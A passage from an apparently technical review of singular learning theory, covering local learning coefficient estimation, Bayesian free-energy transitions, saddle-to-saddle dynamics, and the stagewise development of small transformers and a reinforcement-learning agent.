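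One can also estimate the coefficient from the variance of the loss during sampling, since the variance of the gamma distribution above is $\lambda/a^2$. This doesn't require the loss at the minimum, but slopes push the estimate up, whereas they push the standard estimate down. In Cai's networks, the variance-based estimate fell from 1,385 to 180 between passes 1 and 40, then rose to 228 by pass 100, while the standard estimate rose throughout. The two estimates therefore moved in opposite directions early in training, when the slope is largest. Both rose later, but that rise largely disappeared when Cai subtracted the linear part of the loss. These results come from one small architecture, and a language model might behave differently.

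One reply to this objection is to change the data so that the checkpoint becomes a minimum. Furman and Lau did this for deep linear networks by replacing the training labels with the checkpoint's own outputs, which gives the checkpoint zero loss. The training runs they studied pass near a series of saddle points (flat places that aren't minima), and the network's matrix gains rank as training moves from one to the next. Each drop in the training loss coincided with a rise in the estimated LLC. Relabeling removes the slope at the checkpoint, but the LLC then measures how tightly the weights are constrained by the function the network already computes, rather than by the task it is learning.

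In another reply, Hitchcock and Hoogland point to several studies in which changes in the estimate coincided with qualitative changes in a model's behaviour. This is good evidence that the estimate responds to something real, but weaker evidence that it responds to degeneracy, since slopes and curvatures also change when a model learns something new.

### Is the ordering enough?

In the most modest defence of LLC estimates, Lau and colleagues say the estimates are useful for comparisons where almost everything else stays fixed, but their absolute values can't be calibrated for a real network. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum, and used the same sampler settings within each set of comparisons. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with lower LLC estimates and better accuracy on new images.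 Training loss couldn't distinguish most of the runs because it reached zero in them.

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested ordering directly by counting how many pairs of estimates were in the same order as the true values. The adaptive samplers did best here too, over a wider range of step sizes. But the networks in each size class differed a lot in width and depth, so many of these pairs were probably easy to rank. Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run would usually have much closer values.

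The theory also does not guarantee that estimates at finite settings have the same order as the true LLCs. A quadratic direction with curvature 0.005 has a true LLC of 1/2, but the formula above, again with $a = 100$ and $\gamma = 1$, gives an estimate of about 0.17. The quartic $w^4$ has a true LLC of 1/4 and an estimate of about 0.24 at the same settings. The order is reversed, although both points are exact minima and the calculation involves no sampling error.

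To locate stage boundaries, the estimator must order checkpoints correctly, and its bias must also change slowly from one checkpoint to the next. Otherwise the bias could create a plateau or hide one. Researchers can test for this by re-estimating the whole curve with different settings. A boundary that then moves or vanishes may reflect the sampler more than the model. Cai repeated only the estimates after 1, 40 and 100 passes, at four localization strengths. The variance-based estimate fell and later rose in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and strength, but three checkpoints are too few to show whether the turning point moved.

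## Why would training proceed in stages?

Singular learning theory predicts that as a Bayesian learner sees more data, the probability it assigns shifts abruptly from simple solutions with high loss to more complex solutions with lower loss. Nobody has proved that ordinary training does the same, though the two processes partly match in small models. A rival theory explains similar stages without Bayesian statistics.

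### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over weight settings and updates the probability of each setting according to how well it predicts the data. After $n$ examples, the posterior probability of a setting with average loss $L$ is its prior probability multiplied by $e^{-nL}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

To find how much probability a whole region gets, we add up these contributions. Let $L$ now be the lowest loss in the region and $K$ the excess loss above it. By the volume law, the volume of settings with excess loss below $K$ grows like $K^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the LLC at the best setting. The region's total is therefore proportional to

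$$e^{-nL}\int_0^\infty e^{-nK}K^{\lambda-1}\,dK = e^{-nL}\,\Gamma(\lambda)\,n^{-\lambda}$$

The free energy $F$ is the negative logarithm of this total. The factor $\Gamma(\lambda)$ doesn't depend on $n$, so for large $n$

$$F \approx nL + \lambda\log n$$

Watanabe's full formula also contains the smaller term $-(m-1)\log\log n$, where $m$ is the multiplicity, and a remainder that doesn't grow with $n$. His proof handles the randomness of a finite sample, which this sketch ignores. The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior probability.

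### A worked example

Suppose a model has two good regions. Region 1 has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 5, and Region 2 has a loss of 0.05 and an LLC of 20 (the numbers are invented).

| Examples $n$ | Free energy of region 1 | Free energy of region 2 | Region 2's share of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 134.5 | 188.2 | almost 0% |
| 2,225 | 261.0 | 265.4 | 1% |
| 2,325 | 271.3 | 271.3 | about 50% |
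| 2,425 | 281.5 | 277.1 | 99% |
| 5,000 | 542.6 | 420.3 | almost 100% |

The free energies are equal when $0.05n = 15\log n$, which happens near $n = 2{,}325$. (The equation has another root just above $n = 1$, but the formula is an approximation for large $n$ and means nothing there.)

The free energies change smoothly, but the probabilities depend on them exponentially, so the shift is sudden. Near the crossing, 100 more examples multiply the odds in favour of region 2 by about 78. Nearly all the probability moves to region 2 while the dataset grows by less than 10%.

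In general, the crossing occurs where $n/\log n$ equals the difference in LLC divided by the difference in loss, here $15/0.05 = 300$. This also explains why the loss falls as the LLC rises. Region 2 would be favored at every sample size if its loss and LLC were both lower, and at none if both were higher. Only a region with a lower loss and a higher LLC can be disfavored at first and favored later. A model with many such regions would pass through a series of them, which is the main example of what Watanabe calls the singular learning process.

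The terms the short formula leaves out can move a crossing. If the prior gave region 2 a thousand times less probability, the crossing would come at about 2,480 examples. With smaller samples or larger constants, the effect could be much bigger.

### Sample size and training steps

In the Bayesian result, $n$ is the number of examples, and probability can shift between two distant regions without passing through the settings in between. Gradient descent can't jump like this, because each step depends only on the local slope. The number of training steps can also increase while $n$ stays fixed. Murfet describes the Bayesian transition as a first-order phase transition in the sense of statistical physics, while the training kind belongs to the theory of dynamical systems.

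For the Bayesian result to explain stages in training, at least four things would have to hold:

- Training spends time near the same solutions that dominate the posterior.
- A downhill path, or one that gradient noise can follow, connects each solution to the next.
- More training steps have roughly the same effect as more examples.
- The formula is accurate at realistic sample sizes, even though its proof concerns the limit of infinite data.

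*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent evidence that sample size matters in this way. It derives a similar tradeoff from data compression. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks relied on simple shortcuts when training data was scarce and on more complex features when it was plentiful, in the order the theory predicts. But this result is about the amount of data, so it doesn't show what happens over the steps of a single training run.

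The analogy is also the reason for using plateaus as stage boundaries. In small models, training stays near one solution during a plateau, then moves quickly to the next. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) expect the changes in larger models to be more gradual, with only brief plateaus between them. They therefore treat the plateaus as boundaries and the changes as the stages.

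### A toy model with known solutions

The most direct comparison of the two processes comes from Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. Their network has to reproduce six input numbers after compressing them into two. Exactly one of the six inputs is non-zero in each example. The network computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

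where $W$ has two rows and six columns. Each column is an arrow in the plane that represents one input. Six arrows can't all be perpendicular in two dimensions, so the inputs have to share directions ("superposition"), and the biases $b$ help to suppress the resulting interference.

This model is simple enough for Chen and colleagues to calculate many of its critical points, which are the settings where the gradient is zero. In these solutions, four, five or six of the arrows form a regular polygon, and the network doesn't represent the remaining inputs. For three of them, the exact values are:

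| Solution | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon with a positive bias for the sixth input | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The LLC rises by 1.5 from the pentagon to the hexagon because the hexagon fixes three more numbers (the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and its bias), and each adds 1/2.

For the Bayesian side, the team drew samples from the posterior at many dataset sizes, using ten datasets of each size, and sorted the samples by polygon. The posterior shifted from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 examples. The free energy formula predicts a shift at about 600, which is a close match for a formula about infinite data. Below 400 examples, the sorting was too unreliable for a useful comparison.

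Chen and colleagues ran stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on datasets of 1,000 examples. They started some runs close to a four-sided solution to make them more likely to pass through solutions with high loss. They started another 400 at samples from the posterior for 100 examples. The loss curves had plateaus at the values calculated for the polygons. The paper lists eight kinds of jump, mostly between variants of the four-sided solution. One sequence leads on to the pentagon and then to the pentagon with a positive bias. Every jump lowered the loss and raised the estimated LLC.

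But they never saw training move from the pentagon to the hexagon, which is the clearest transition in the posterior. They suggest this move may be possible but very unlikely at any given step. The pentagon with a positive bias has the same LLC as the hexagon and a higher loss, so the two main terms of the formula favour the hexagon at every sample size. A run that stays at that pentagon has reached a solution a Bayesian learner would mostly avoid.

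Chen and colleagues therefore propose only a one-way link, the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis". It holds that whenever training jumps from one solution to another, there is some sample size at which the new solution's free energy falls below the old one's. This is a fairly weak condition, because a third solution could hold most of the posterior throughout. Their analysis supports the hypothesis for six of the eight jumps and is inconclusive for the other two. The toy model is good evidence that the theory can identify where training pauses and in which direction complexity changes, but not that it can predict which jumps will happen or when.

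### Stages in reinforcement learning

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to agents that learn from rewards. An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A policy's regret is how far its average reward falls short of the best possible. The extended formula replaces loss with regret, and examples with attempts at the task, so it likewise predicts that training should move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. The main theorem assumes that no attempt can earn more than the optimal reward for its starting position. This holds, for example, in a deterministic environment where the network can represent an optimal policy.

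They tested the prediction on a mouse that has to find cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. The reward is 1 for reaching the cheese, reduced by 2% for every extra step. In 40% of attempts the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. The agent is a network with 15 convolutional layers. Because the grid has only 14,520 possible states, they could calculate the regret exactly.

Training usually went through three phases. The LLC estimates below come from 25 runs with different random seeds:

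| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The regret dropped quickly between phases while the LLC rose quickly. The differences are large compared with the variation between runs. However, the team chose these settings because they produced the most runs with two transitions. When each extra step reduced the reward by only 1% and the cheese was in a random position in at least 60% of attempts, the agents skipped phase 2.

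Elliott and colleagues argue that an early policy isn't necessarily a rough version of the final one. If training stopped in phase 2, the agent would head for the corner instead of the cheese, the intended goal. They connect this to AI alignment, since training could favour a simpler policy with the wrong goal over a more complex policy with the right one. The experiment shows that the agent's behaviour changes in kind, but not whether the network rebuilds its internal computation, because the network could reuse in phase 3 most of what it learned in phase 2.

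In every run, the LLC estimate also fell gradually within phase 3, while the policy and regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues think SGD was finding simpler ways to represent the same solution. If so, the LLC can reveal internal changes that don't show in behaviour. Flatter curvature in some directions could also lower the estimate, so I would want to see a matching change in the network's components before accepting their explanation.

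### Skalse's criticism

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), the alignment researcher Joar Skalse accepts the theory's theorems but denies that they explain why neural networks generalise to new data. A large network could fit its training data with many different functions, most of which would do badly on new data, yet training tends to find ones that do well.

Skalse argues that the explanation must depend on the prior and on which function each weight setting computes, and that singular learning theory explains little about either. A low LLC doesn't make a function simple in any ordinary sense. His example is a model that learns polynomials up to degree four, where the constant term is a single weight, the coefficient of $x$ is a product of two weights, and so on up to a product of five weights for $x^4$. He argues that, given the single data point $(1, 1)$, the model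 would be biased toward a needlessly complicated fit such as $x^4$, because the weights can move in more directions without changing that function.

This example doesn't seem to work. With enough data to determine the polynomial, each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2 to the LLC, whether or not its true value is zero (the calculation is the same as for $u^2v^2$), so every polynomial in the model has an LLC of 5/2. The multiplicity does differ, but it favours the constant function over $x^4$. Skalse's general point still holds, because Lau and colleagues' lookup-table example supports it.

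In the comments on Skalse's post, Murfet said the theory comes close to explaining how a model with so many weights can generalise at all, but doesn't explain why neural networks in particular do so on real data. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet also accepted that some introductions to the theory had made it sound stronger than the results justify. Skalse agreed that a low LLC almost certainly goes with simplicity in actual neural networks, and that the theory would probably be useful for understanding abrupt changes in training.

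They disagree more about the theory's assumptions. Skalse objects to taking the limit of infinite data, where classical theory already guarantees good generalisation. Murfet regards the formula's accuracy at finite sample sizes as an empirical question. He found the polygon results encouraging but left the question open for language models. Skalse also considers the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent minor, because he thinks the two give similar results in practice. Murfet considers it larger, and the missing hexagon transition supports his view.

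A later post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, sharpens the objection about finite data. It argues that the formula's errors could be enormous in networks with many weights, and that the theory requires degeneracies to be exact. The loss $w^4 + 0.01w^2$, for example, is almost, but not exactly, degenerate at zero. Its true LLC is 1/2 because the quadratic term dominates very close to zero. But until $n$ reaches roughly 10,000, the quartic term matters more, and the posterior behaves as if the LLC were closer to 1/4. The theoretical coefficient may therefore be the wrong one for the free energy formula at a realistic sample size.

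This criticism damages claims about stages more than Skalse's argument about generalisation does. A theory can describe the order in which a network finds solutions without explaining why those solutions work on new data, but it can't describe that order if it assigns the solutions the wrong free energies.

### Saddle-to-saddle dynamics

Stages can also arise from gradient descent alone. Consider a network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, that multiplies its input by $ab$ and has to learn to multiply by $s$. With suitably scaled inputs, its loss is $\tfrac12(s - ab)^2$. The point $a = b = 0$ is a saddle, where the loss can fall only if both weights change together. If both weights start at the same small positive value, their product $p = ab$ changes over training time $t$ as

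$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p(s - p)$$

While $p$ is tiny, it grows slowly and the loss stays almost flat. Then $p$ rises quickly and levels off at $s$. If a network contains two such pairs of weights, with targets of 2 and 1, and both products start at one millionth, the first gets halfway to its target at $t \approx 3.6$ and the second at $t \approx 6.9$. The loss plateaus, drops, plateaus again and drops again, although the data never changes.

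In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) conjectured that when a deep linear network starts with very small weights, training passes near a series of saddles, and the rank of the combined matrix increases from one to the next. In their example, a four-layer network learning a matrix of rank 3 showed three plateaus. They proved only the first move, from the saddle at zero to a saddle of rank 1, and for networks with more than three layers they guaranteed it with probability at least one half.

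Extending the proof to ordinary networks is difficult. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) studies deep nonlinear networks, but its theory covers only the escape from the first saddle.

Both accounts predict that loss falls while complexity rises, so an LLC that rises in steps doesn't distinguish between them. Furman and Lau's results for deep linear networks, for example, fit both. The accounts could also be compatible, since saddles could explain how training moves while the LLC measures complexity in linear networks and beyond.

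In the Bayesian account, the amount of data controls the stages, while in the saddle account, training time and the size of the initial weights do. Jacot and colleagues show that in wide linear networks, large enough initial weights put the network close to a global minimum and far from any saddle, so the loss falls without long plateaus. The free energy formula doesn't depend on where training starts, so it can't by itself explain this effect of the initial weights. I think the saddle account better explains why training pauses, at least in linear networks.

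### Why would the LLC fall?

Neither account, in its standard form, predicts stages in which the LLC falls. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics add rank, and the usual Bayesian transition moves to a solution with lower loss and higher LLC. But Hoogland and colleagues observed such stages in transformers, and the estimated LLC also fell during phase 3 of the mouse experiment. These cases are also hard to reconcile with the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, since Chen and colleagues identify a rise in the LLC as the main condition a jump in training must meet.

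Hoogland and colleagues point out that a lower local learning coefficient (LLC) at the same loss would also reduce the free energy. With 10,000 examples, lowering the LLC from 20 to 15 reduces the $\lambda\log n$ term by about 46, so a Bayesian learner would strongly favour the more degenerate solution.

However, this doesn't explain why the fall comes late. If two solutions have the same loss, the main terms of the formula favour the one with the lower LLC at every sample size, so there is no crossing. The constant terms could produce a late crossing. Suppose the solution with the lower LLC starts with a penalty of 40 because the prior gives it little probability. It then overtakes when $5\log n = 40$, at about 3,000 examples. Hoogland and colleagues mention that such lower-order terms may play a role, but nobody has measured them in a transformer.

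Gradient descent might also need time to find the simpler solution after it has reached a low loss. In *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024) proved a result of this kind for a class of two-layer networks. When they add random noise to the training labels, SGD keeps moving through solutions that fit the data perfectly to flatter ones, until every neuron computes the same linear feature. They measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian, which can change when the LLC doesn't. Hoogland and colleagues say that fully explaining the stages in which the LLC falls is still an open problem.

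## Which stages appear in small transformers?

The latest version of *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed answer. It divides the training of two small transformers into five stages each. One is a language model, which first learns which tokens tend to follow others, then longer common sequences, and then the two parts of the induction circuit. The other learns to do linear regression from examples in its input. Most of the stages coincide with a recognisable change in the model, but the last stage of each model remains unexplained. The LLC falls in three of the ten stages.

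### How to find a boundary

The procedure uses only the LLC curve, so nobody has to decide beforehand which abilities or circuits to look for. It has four steps:

1. Estimate the LLC at many checkpoints. Use the same random seed each time, so that every checkpoint gets the same minibatches and the same noise.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the estimates with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for fitting curves to noisy data.
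3. Calculate the slope of this curve against the logarithm of the training step.
4. Mark a boundary wherever the slope is approximately zero.

The slope of the LLC curve passes through zero at a peak or a trough, but if the LLC rises, levels off and then rises again, the slope may come close to zero without reaching it. The researchers therefore choose a tolerance and mark the checkpoint where the slope is closest to zero, if the slope there is within that tolerance.

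Changes happen during stages and pause at the boundaries between them. Induction heads, for example, form during the stage from step 8,500 to step 17,000. Comparing the checkpoints at the start and end of a stage shows what changed.

The logarithm matters because the LLC, like the loss, changes more slowly as training goes on. In the language model, the LLC rose about 75 times as fast per step in the second stage as in the fifth, but only about 7 times as fast on the logarithmic scale. A tolerance for the per-step slope that suits early training would count most of late training as flat.

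The language model trained on 5 million sequences, for which the theoretically recommended $n\beta$ is about 324,000. Hoogland and colleagues sampled with 21.7, because a larger value requires smaller steps and longer chains. They also used a strong pull towards the checkpoint, with $\gamma = 100$. By the earlier formula for a quadratic direction, a direction then needs a curvature of about 4.6 to contribute half of its full value, so the estimates mostly reflect the most sharply curved directions. Over the whole run, the estimate rose by about 58, while the theoretical upper limit for a model of this size is about 1.7 million. These estimates, too, are useful only for comparing checkpoints.

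It is also expensive. Estimating the curve took about 200 hours on one GPU, compared with about 6 hours to train the model.

### Five stages in a language model

The language model has two layers of eight attention heads, no MLP layers and about 3.4 million weights. Hoogland and colleagues chose this design to compare their results with the work of Olsson's team on induction heads. They trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens of varied text. They kept the learning rate constant, so changes in it cannot explain the stages.

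| Stage | Training steps | Change in test loss (nats) | Change in estimated LLC | Main change in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learns common longer sequences and starts to use position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
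| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None found |

In LM1, the model learns bigram statistics, or how often each token follows each other token. To measure this, the team counted the bigrams in the training data and calculated the cross-entropy between those frequencies and the model's predictions at 5,000 positions. A lower score means the model's predictions are closer to the bigram frequencies. The score reached its minimum around step 900, only 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value. The model had learned, for instance, that "out" often follows "ab".

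This stage may stand out because the model's vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, a tenth of GPT-2's. With a larger vocabulary, each bigram would be rarer, and Hoogland and colleagues think the pause at step 900 might then be less prominent.

In LM2, the model learns common sequences of three and four tokens, such as the pieces of "Python" and "honorable". The team measured this with an n-gram score, which is the average loss at the $n$th token of ordinary text divided by the loss on the last token of 1,000 common $n$-token sequences. The score rises only if the model improves more on the common sequences than on ordinary text, which helps distinguish learning these sequences from getting better at using context in general. It rose a lot during LM2 for sequences of three and four tokens. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes LM2 more broadly, as the learning of multigrams, which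 are common sequences whose tokens need not be adjacent. The n-gram score covers only adjacent tokens, so it supports the narrower description.

The model also starts to use position in LM2. It has a learned vector for each of its 1,024 input positions, and setting them all to zero barely changed the loss until about step 900, then raised it by increasing amounts. This fits with the other two measurements, because a bigram prediction needs only the current token, while continuing a longer sequence also requires information about the tokens immediately before it. By step 6,400, the position vectors lay roughly along a line, with one direction accounting for 94% of their variation, compared with about 61% for a random walk. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this arrangement makes it easier for a head to attend to several recent tokens.

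### The induction circuit forms across several stages

The table suggests that the induction circuit starts to form in LM3, but its wiring starts earlier. Hoogland and colleagues measured how strongly the keys of a second-layer head depend on what a first-layer head writes, with the score

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}W_{OV}\rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}\rVert\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert}$$

Here the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the first-layer head writes, the matrix $W_{QK}$ determines where the second-layer head attends, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score depends only on the weights, so it can rise before the model's behaviour changes.

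The seventh and eighth heads in the second layer became induction heads. Their scores with first-layer heads began to rise near the start of LM2, thousands of steps before they attended to repeated tokens. They then kept their connections to the two first-layer heads that became previous-token heads, while their connections to other first-layer heads weakened. A researcher who looked only at outputs and attention patterns during LM2 would have missed most of this. The circuit therefore began forming before the boundary at step 6,500.

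To track the previous-token heads, the team measured how strongly each head attended to the preceding token in random sequences. This score rose through LM3 and LM4 for the second and fifth heads in the first layer. To track the induction heads, the team used random sequences in which one token appears twice and measured how strongly each head attended to the earlier occurrence. This score rose in LM4.

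In-context learning improved at the same time, as measured by the score Olsson and colleagues used. LM4 covers roughly 0.9 to 1.7 billion training tokens, overlapping the window of 1 to 3 billion in which Olsson's team saw the same change in small models.

Before this happens, the two-layer model goes through strategies much like those Olsson and colleagues found in fully trained models with fewer layers.

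### LM3 and LM5 are hard to explain

The LLC falls during LM3, even though a new structure is forming. If the LLC measures complexity, one would expect it to rise. The fall is small, about 3% of the LLC's increase up to then. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that it may have to do with interaction between heads, but they leave the question to future work.

I doubt any explanation of the falling LLC that depends on the induction circuit, because the LLC also fell in a one-layer model of a kind that can't form an ordinary induction circuit. At step 900, this model's predictions were closest to bigram statistics, it started to use position, and it began to improve suddenly on common longer sequences, as the two-layer model did at that step. But its LLC had been falling since step 400, so step 900 was its second boundary, not its first. Two models can therefore learn the same things at the same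 time while their LLC curves have different shapes.

In both models, the fall came just before a bump in the loss curve, so the gradient of the loss might be responsible. By Cai's formula, with these sampler settings, a gradient can lower the estimate by up to about 4.7 times its squared length. A rise of a third in the squared length during LM3 could therefore produce the whole fall without any change in degeneracy. Measuring the gradient at these checkpoints would show whether such a rise is realistic.

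LM5 takes up two thirds of the training run. The loss fell by 0.34 nats in this stage, nearly as much as in LM4, so the geometric mean of the correct token's probability rose by about 40%. Yet the team found no significant change in the model's behaviour or structure. The model kept learning, so either the learning was spread over many small improvements or the team's measurements missed what changed. *Embryology of a Language Model* also lists the main changes in LM5 as undetermined.

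### Five stages in a regression model

The second transformer does a task for which the best possible solution is known. Each input sequence has its own hidden list of four numbers, $t$, drawn at random. The model sees up to eight examples, each with four numbers $x$ and an output $y = t \cdot x$ plus some noise. It has to predict each $y$ from its $x$ and the earlier examples. Because $t$ changes with every sequence, the model can't memorise it in its weights and has to infer it from the context.

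This model has two attention layers of four heads each, MLP layers, and about 52,000 weights. It trained for 500,000 steps, and its loss is the squared error of its predictions.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in test loss | Change in estimated LLC | Main change in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learns the best guess that ignores the earlier examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns to use the earlier examples |
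| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Many weights in the final layer normalization shrink to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The shrinkage spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None found |

In LR1, as in LM1, the model learns the best prediction it can make from the current token alone. The hidden numbers average zero, so without any examples the best guess for $y$ is zero. Shortly after LR1 ended, the average squared prediction fell to 0.1, less than the variance of the noise. In a related experiment, the team trained models on a fixed set of hidden lists, whose average isn't exactly zero. At their closest, these models' predictions were nearer to those of the average list than to zero, which suggests that the models had learned the average task and not just to output small numbers.

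The stage LR2 contains several changes, none of which has its own boundary in the LLC curve. The model started to learn from the examples, but at first it got better at early predictions and worse at later ones. After about step 23,000, the benefit of having more than four examples stopped growing, while the benefit of the first few continued to increase. The four numbers in $x$ and the single number $y$ initially occupied five separate directions of the residual stream. Near the end of LR2, one of these directions nearly disappeared, and the model began to represent $x$ and $y$ in the same four-dimensional space. Around the same time, several attention heads began attending to the same positions regardless of what the input contained.

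### The model simplifies and becomes less robust

In LR3 and LR4, the estimated LLC fell by 56.4, about a third of its earlier rise. The clearest structural change in these stages is in layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before it enters a layer and then multiplies each of its 64 dimensions by a learned weight. In the normalization just before the output, most of these weights went to zero, so the model came to compute its output from a handful of dimensions. In LR4, the same thing happened in earlier layers, especially before the first attention layer. The team used neither weight decay nor dropout, so nothing in the training setup explicitly rewarded small weights.

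This could explain why the LLC fell. If the model ignores a dimension, the weights that affect only that dimension can change freely. Each weight that stops mattering lowers the LLC by 1/2, so the whole fall would correspond to about 113 of the model's 52,000 weights. But this calculation assumes that the ignored dimensions have weights of exactly zero, and in practice they are only close to zero. Hoogland and colleagues offer the explanation as a conjecture and say they may have missed other causes.

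The learning rate may also have influenced the LLC. For this model, it rose steadily until step 250,000 and then fell, so it was rising during most of LR3 and LR4. Lau and colleagues found lower LLC estimates in image classifiers trained with higher learning rates. The learning rate can't be the whole explanation, since the LLC rose strongly in LR2 while the learning rate was also rising. Repeating the run with a constant learning rate would separate its effect from other causes.

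The simpler model was also less robust. During LR3 and LR4, it kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large $x$. The decline was clear when the variance of $x$ was more than about three times its normal value, which makes the inputs about 1.7 times as large as usual. The model continued to improve on unusual hidden lists $t$. A test on typical data would have shown only small, steady gains throughout these two stages.

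### How attention heads divide a sorting task

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) describes a model whose heads already sort the list and then change how they divide the work, whereas in the language model new heads take on new roles. The sorting model has one layer, two attention heads and no MLP layers. It receives ten different numbers between 0 and 50, followed by a separator, and has to output them in order.

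Suppose that the list is 8, 3, 5, and the model has already written 3. A head attends to the numbers in the list that are larger than 3, and most strongly to the smallest of them. It then copies that number, 5, to the output. Both heads can do this, and the way they share the work changes during training:

1. In the first hundred or so steps, the model learns to sort. The loss falls quickly and the LLC rises quickly.
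2. Both heads then copy overlapping ranges of numbers. The loss and the LLC stay roughly constant.
3. The heads divide the numbers between them, so that each handles its own ranges. The loss falls further and the LLC falls too.

This counts as a reorganization in this report because the model keeps doing the same task while its components divide the work differently. In the third stage, only one head still copies a number that both copied before. The LLC also fell when Urdshals and Urdshals trained the model without weight decay, so the simplification doesn't depend on a penalty for large weights.

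The training data affects the heads' final arrangement. When neighbouring numbers in the lists were closer together, with an average gap of 2.2 instead of 4.7, the heads first divided the numbers as before. Then one head's share gradually shrank until it switched to copy-suppression, lowering the probability of the numbers it attends to, while the other head copied all the numbers. The LLC kept falling until the switch. Removing the suppressing head at the end of training left accuracy unchanged but raised the loss slightly, because the model became less confident in its correct answers.

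The roles the heads learned depended on how much the gaps varied as well as on their average. With an average gap of about 5, one head handled nearly all of the task when the gaps varied little, copy-suppression appeared when they varied more, and the heads divided the numbers between them when the gaps varied most.

The LLC didn't register every change of this kind. Urdshals and Urdshals report several mismatches:

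- In a model with three heads, the third head switched to copy-suppression at around step 5,900. Performance on lists of close numbers improved, but the LLC showed nothing.
- In a model that sorted numbers from a range four times as large, one head eventually extended its copying to the whole range. The loss fell slightly, and the LLC didn't.
- When they trained a model on lists with some neighbouring numbers swapped, the heads specialised in a different way, again without a fall in the LLC.
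- In a model with a single head, the LLC fell slightly although there was no work to divide.

Neither a stable local learning coefficient (LLC) nor a small fall in it is enough to establish whether a transformer has reorganized. The models are tiny, and Urdshals and Urdshals tested only three random seeds for the main one, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that the LLC can fail to reflect a head's change of role.

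The study also shows that the definition of a stage is partly a convention. Urdshals and Urdshals set their boundaries partly by eye, using the loss, the LLC and the heads' weight matrices. They note that they would have missed the second stage, in which the heads overlap, if they had placed boundaries only at peaks and troughs in the LLC. The LLC is nearly flat during that stage, so Hoogland and colleagues' procedure would probably treat the whole stage as a boundary between two others.

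### Would another run give the same stages?

Hoogland and colleagues trained each of their models with five random seeds, which changed the initial weights and the order of the data. LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five language models. LM5 split into two stages in three of them, but the estimates are noisy late in training and the team draws no conclusions from the split. All five regression models showed LR1 to LR5, with very little variation. The main stages therefore recur across runs. However, this test compared LLC curves, and the team describes its interpretations of the stages as specific to the main runs. It also doesn't claim that models with other architectures or data would develop in the same way.

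The boundaries also depend on the analyst's choices. Hoogland and colleagues list the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether time is ordinary or logarithmic, and the tolerance. Once the analyst fixes these, the procedure needs no further judgement.

Some boundaries depend on these choices more than others. For a given smooth curve, the slope against $\log t$ is $t$ times the slope against $t$, so both are zero at the same steps. Peaks and troughs therefore stay where they are when the time scale or the tolerance changes. These are the boundaries at 6,500 and 8,500 steps in the language model and at 40,000 and 320,000 steps in the regression model. The LLC moves in the same direction on both sides of the other four boundaries, so its slope there may never reach zero, and a stricter tolerance could remove those boundaries.

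Stronger smoothing can remove a peak and a trough that are close together. LM3 is the most vulnerable to this because it is short and the LLC falls only slightly during it. I would still count it as a real feature of the LLC curve, since it appears with all five seeds, but I am less confident that it reflects a real change in degeneracy.

When the team re-estimated the regression model's LLC with different sampler seeds, the estimates had an average standard deviation of 4.2. The rise of 3.56 in LR5 is smaller than that, while the fall of 44.1 in LR4 is about ten times as large. Using the same seed at every checkpoint should make the differences between checkpoints more reliable than the standard deviation implies, but the LLC could still be nearly constant during LR5.

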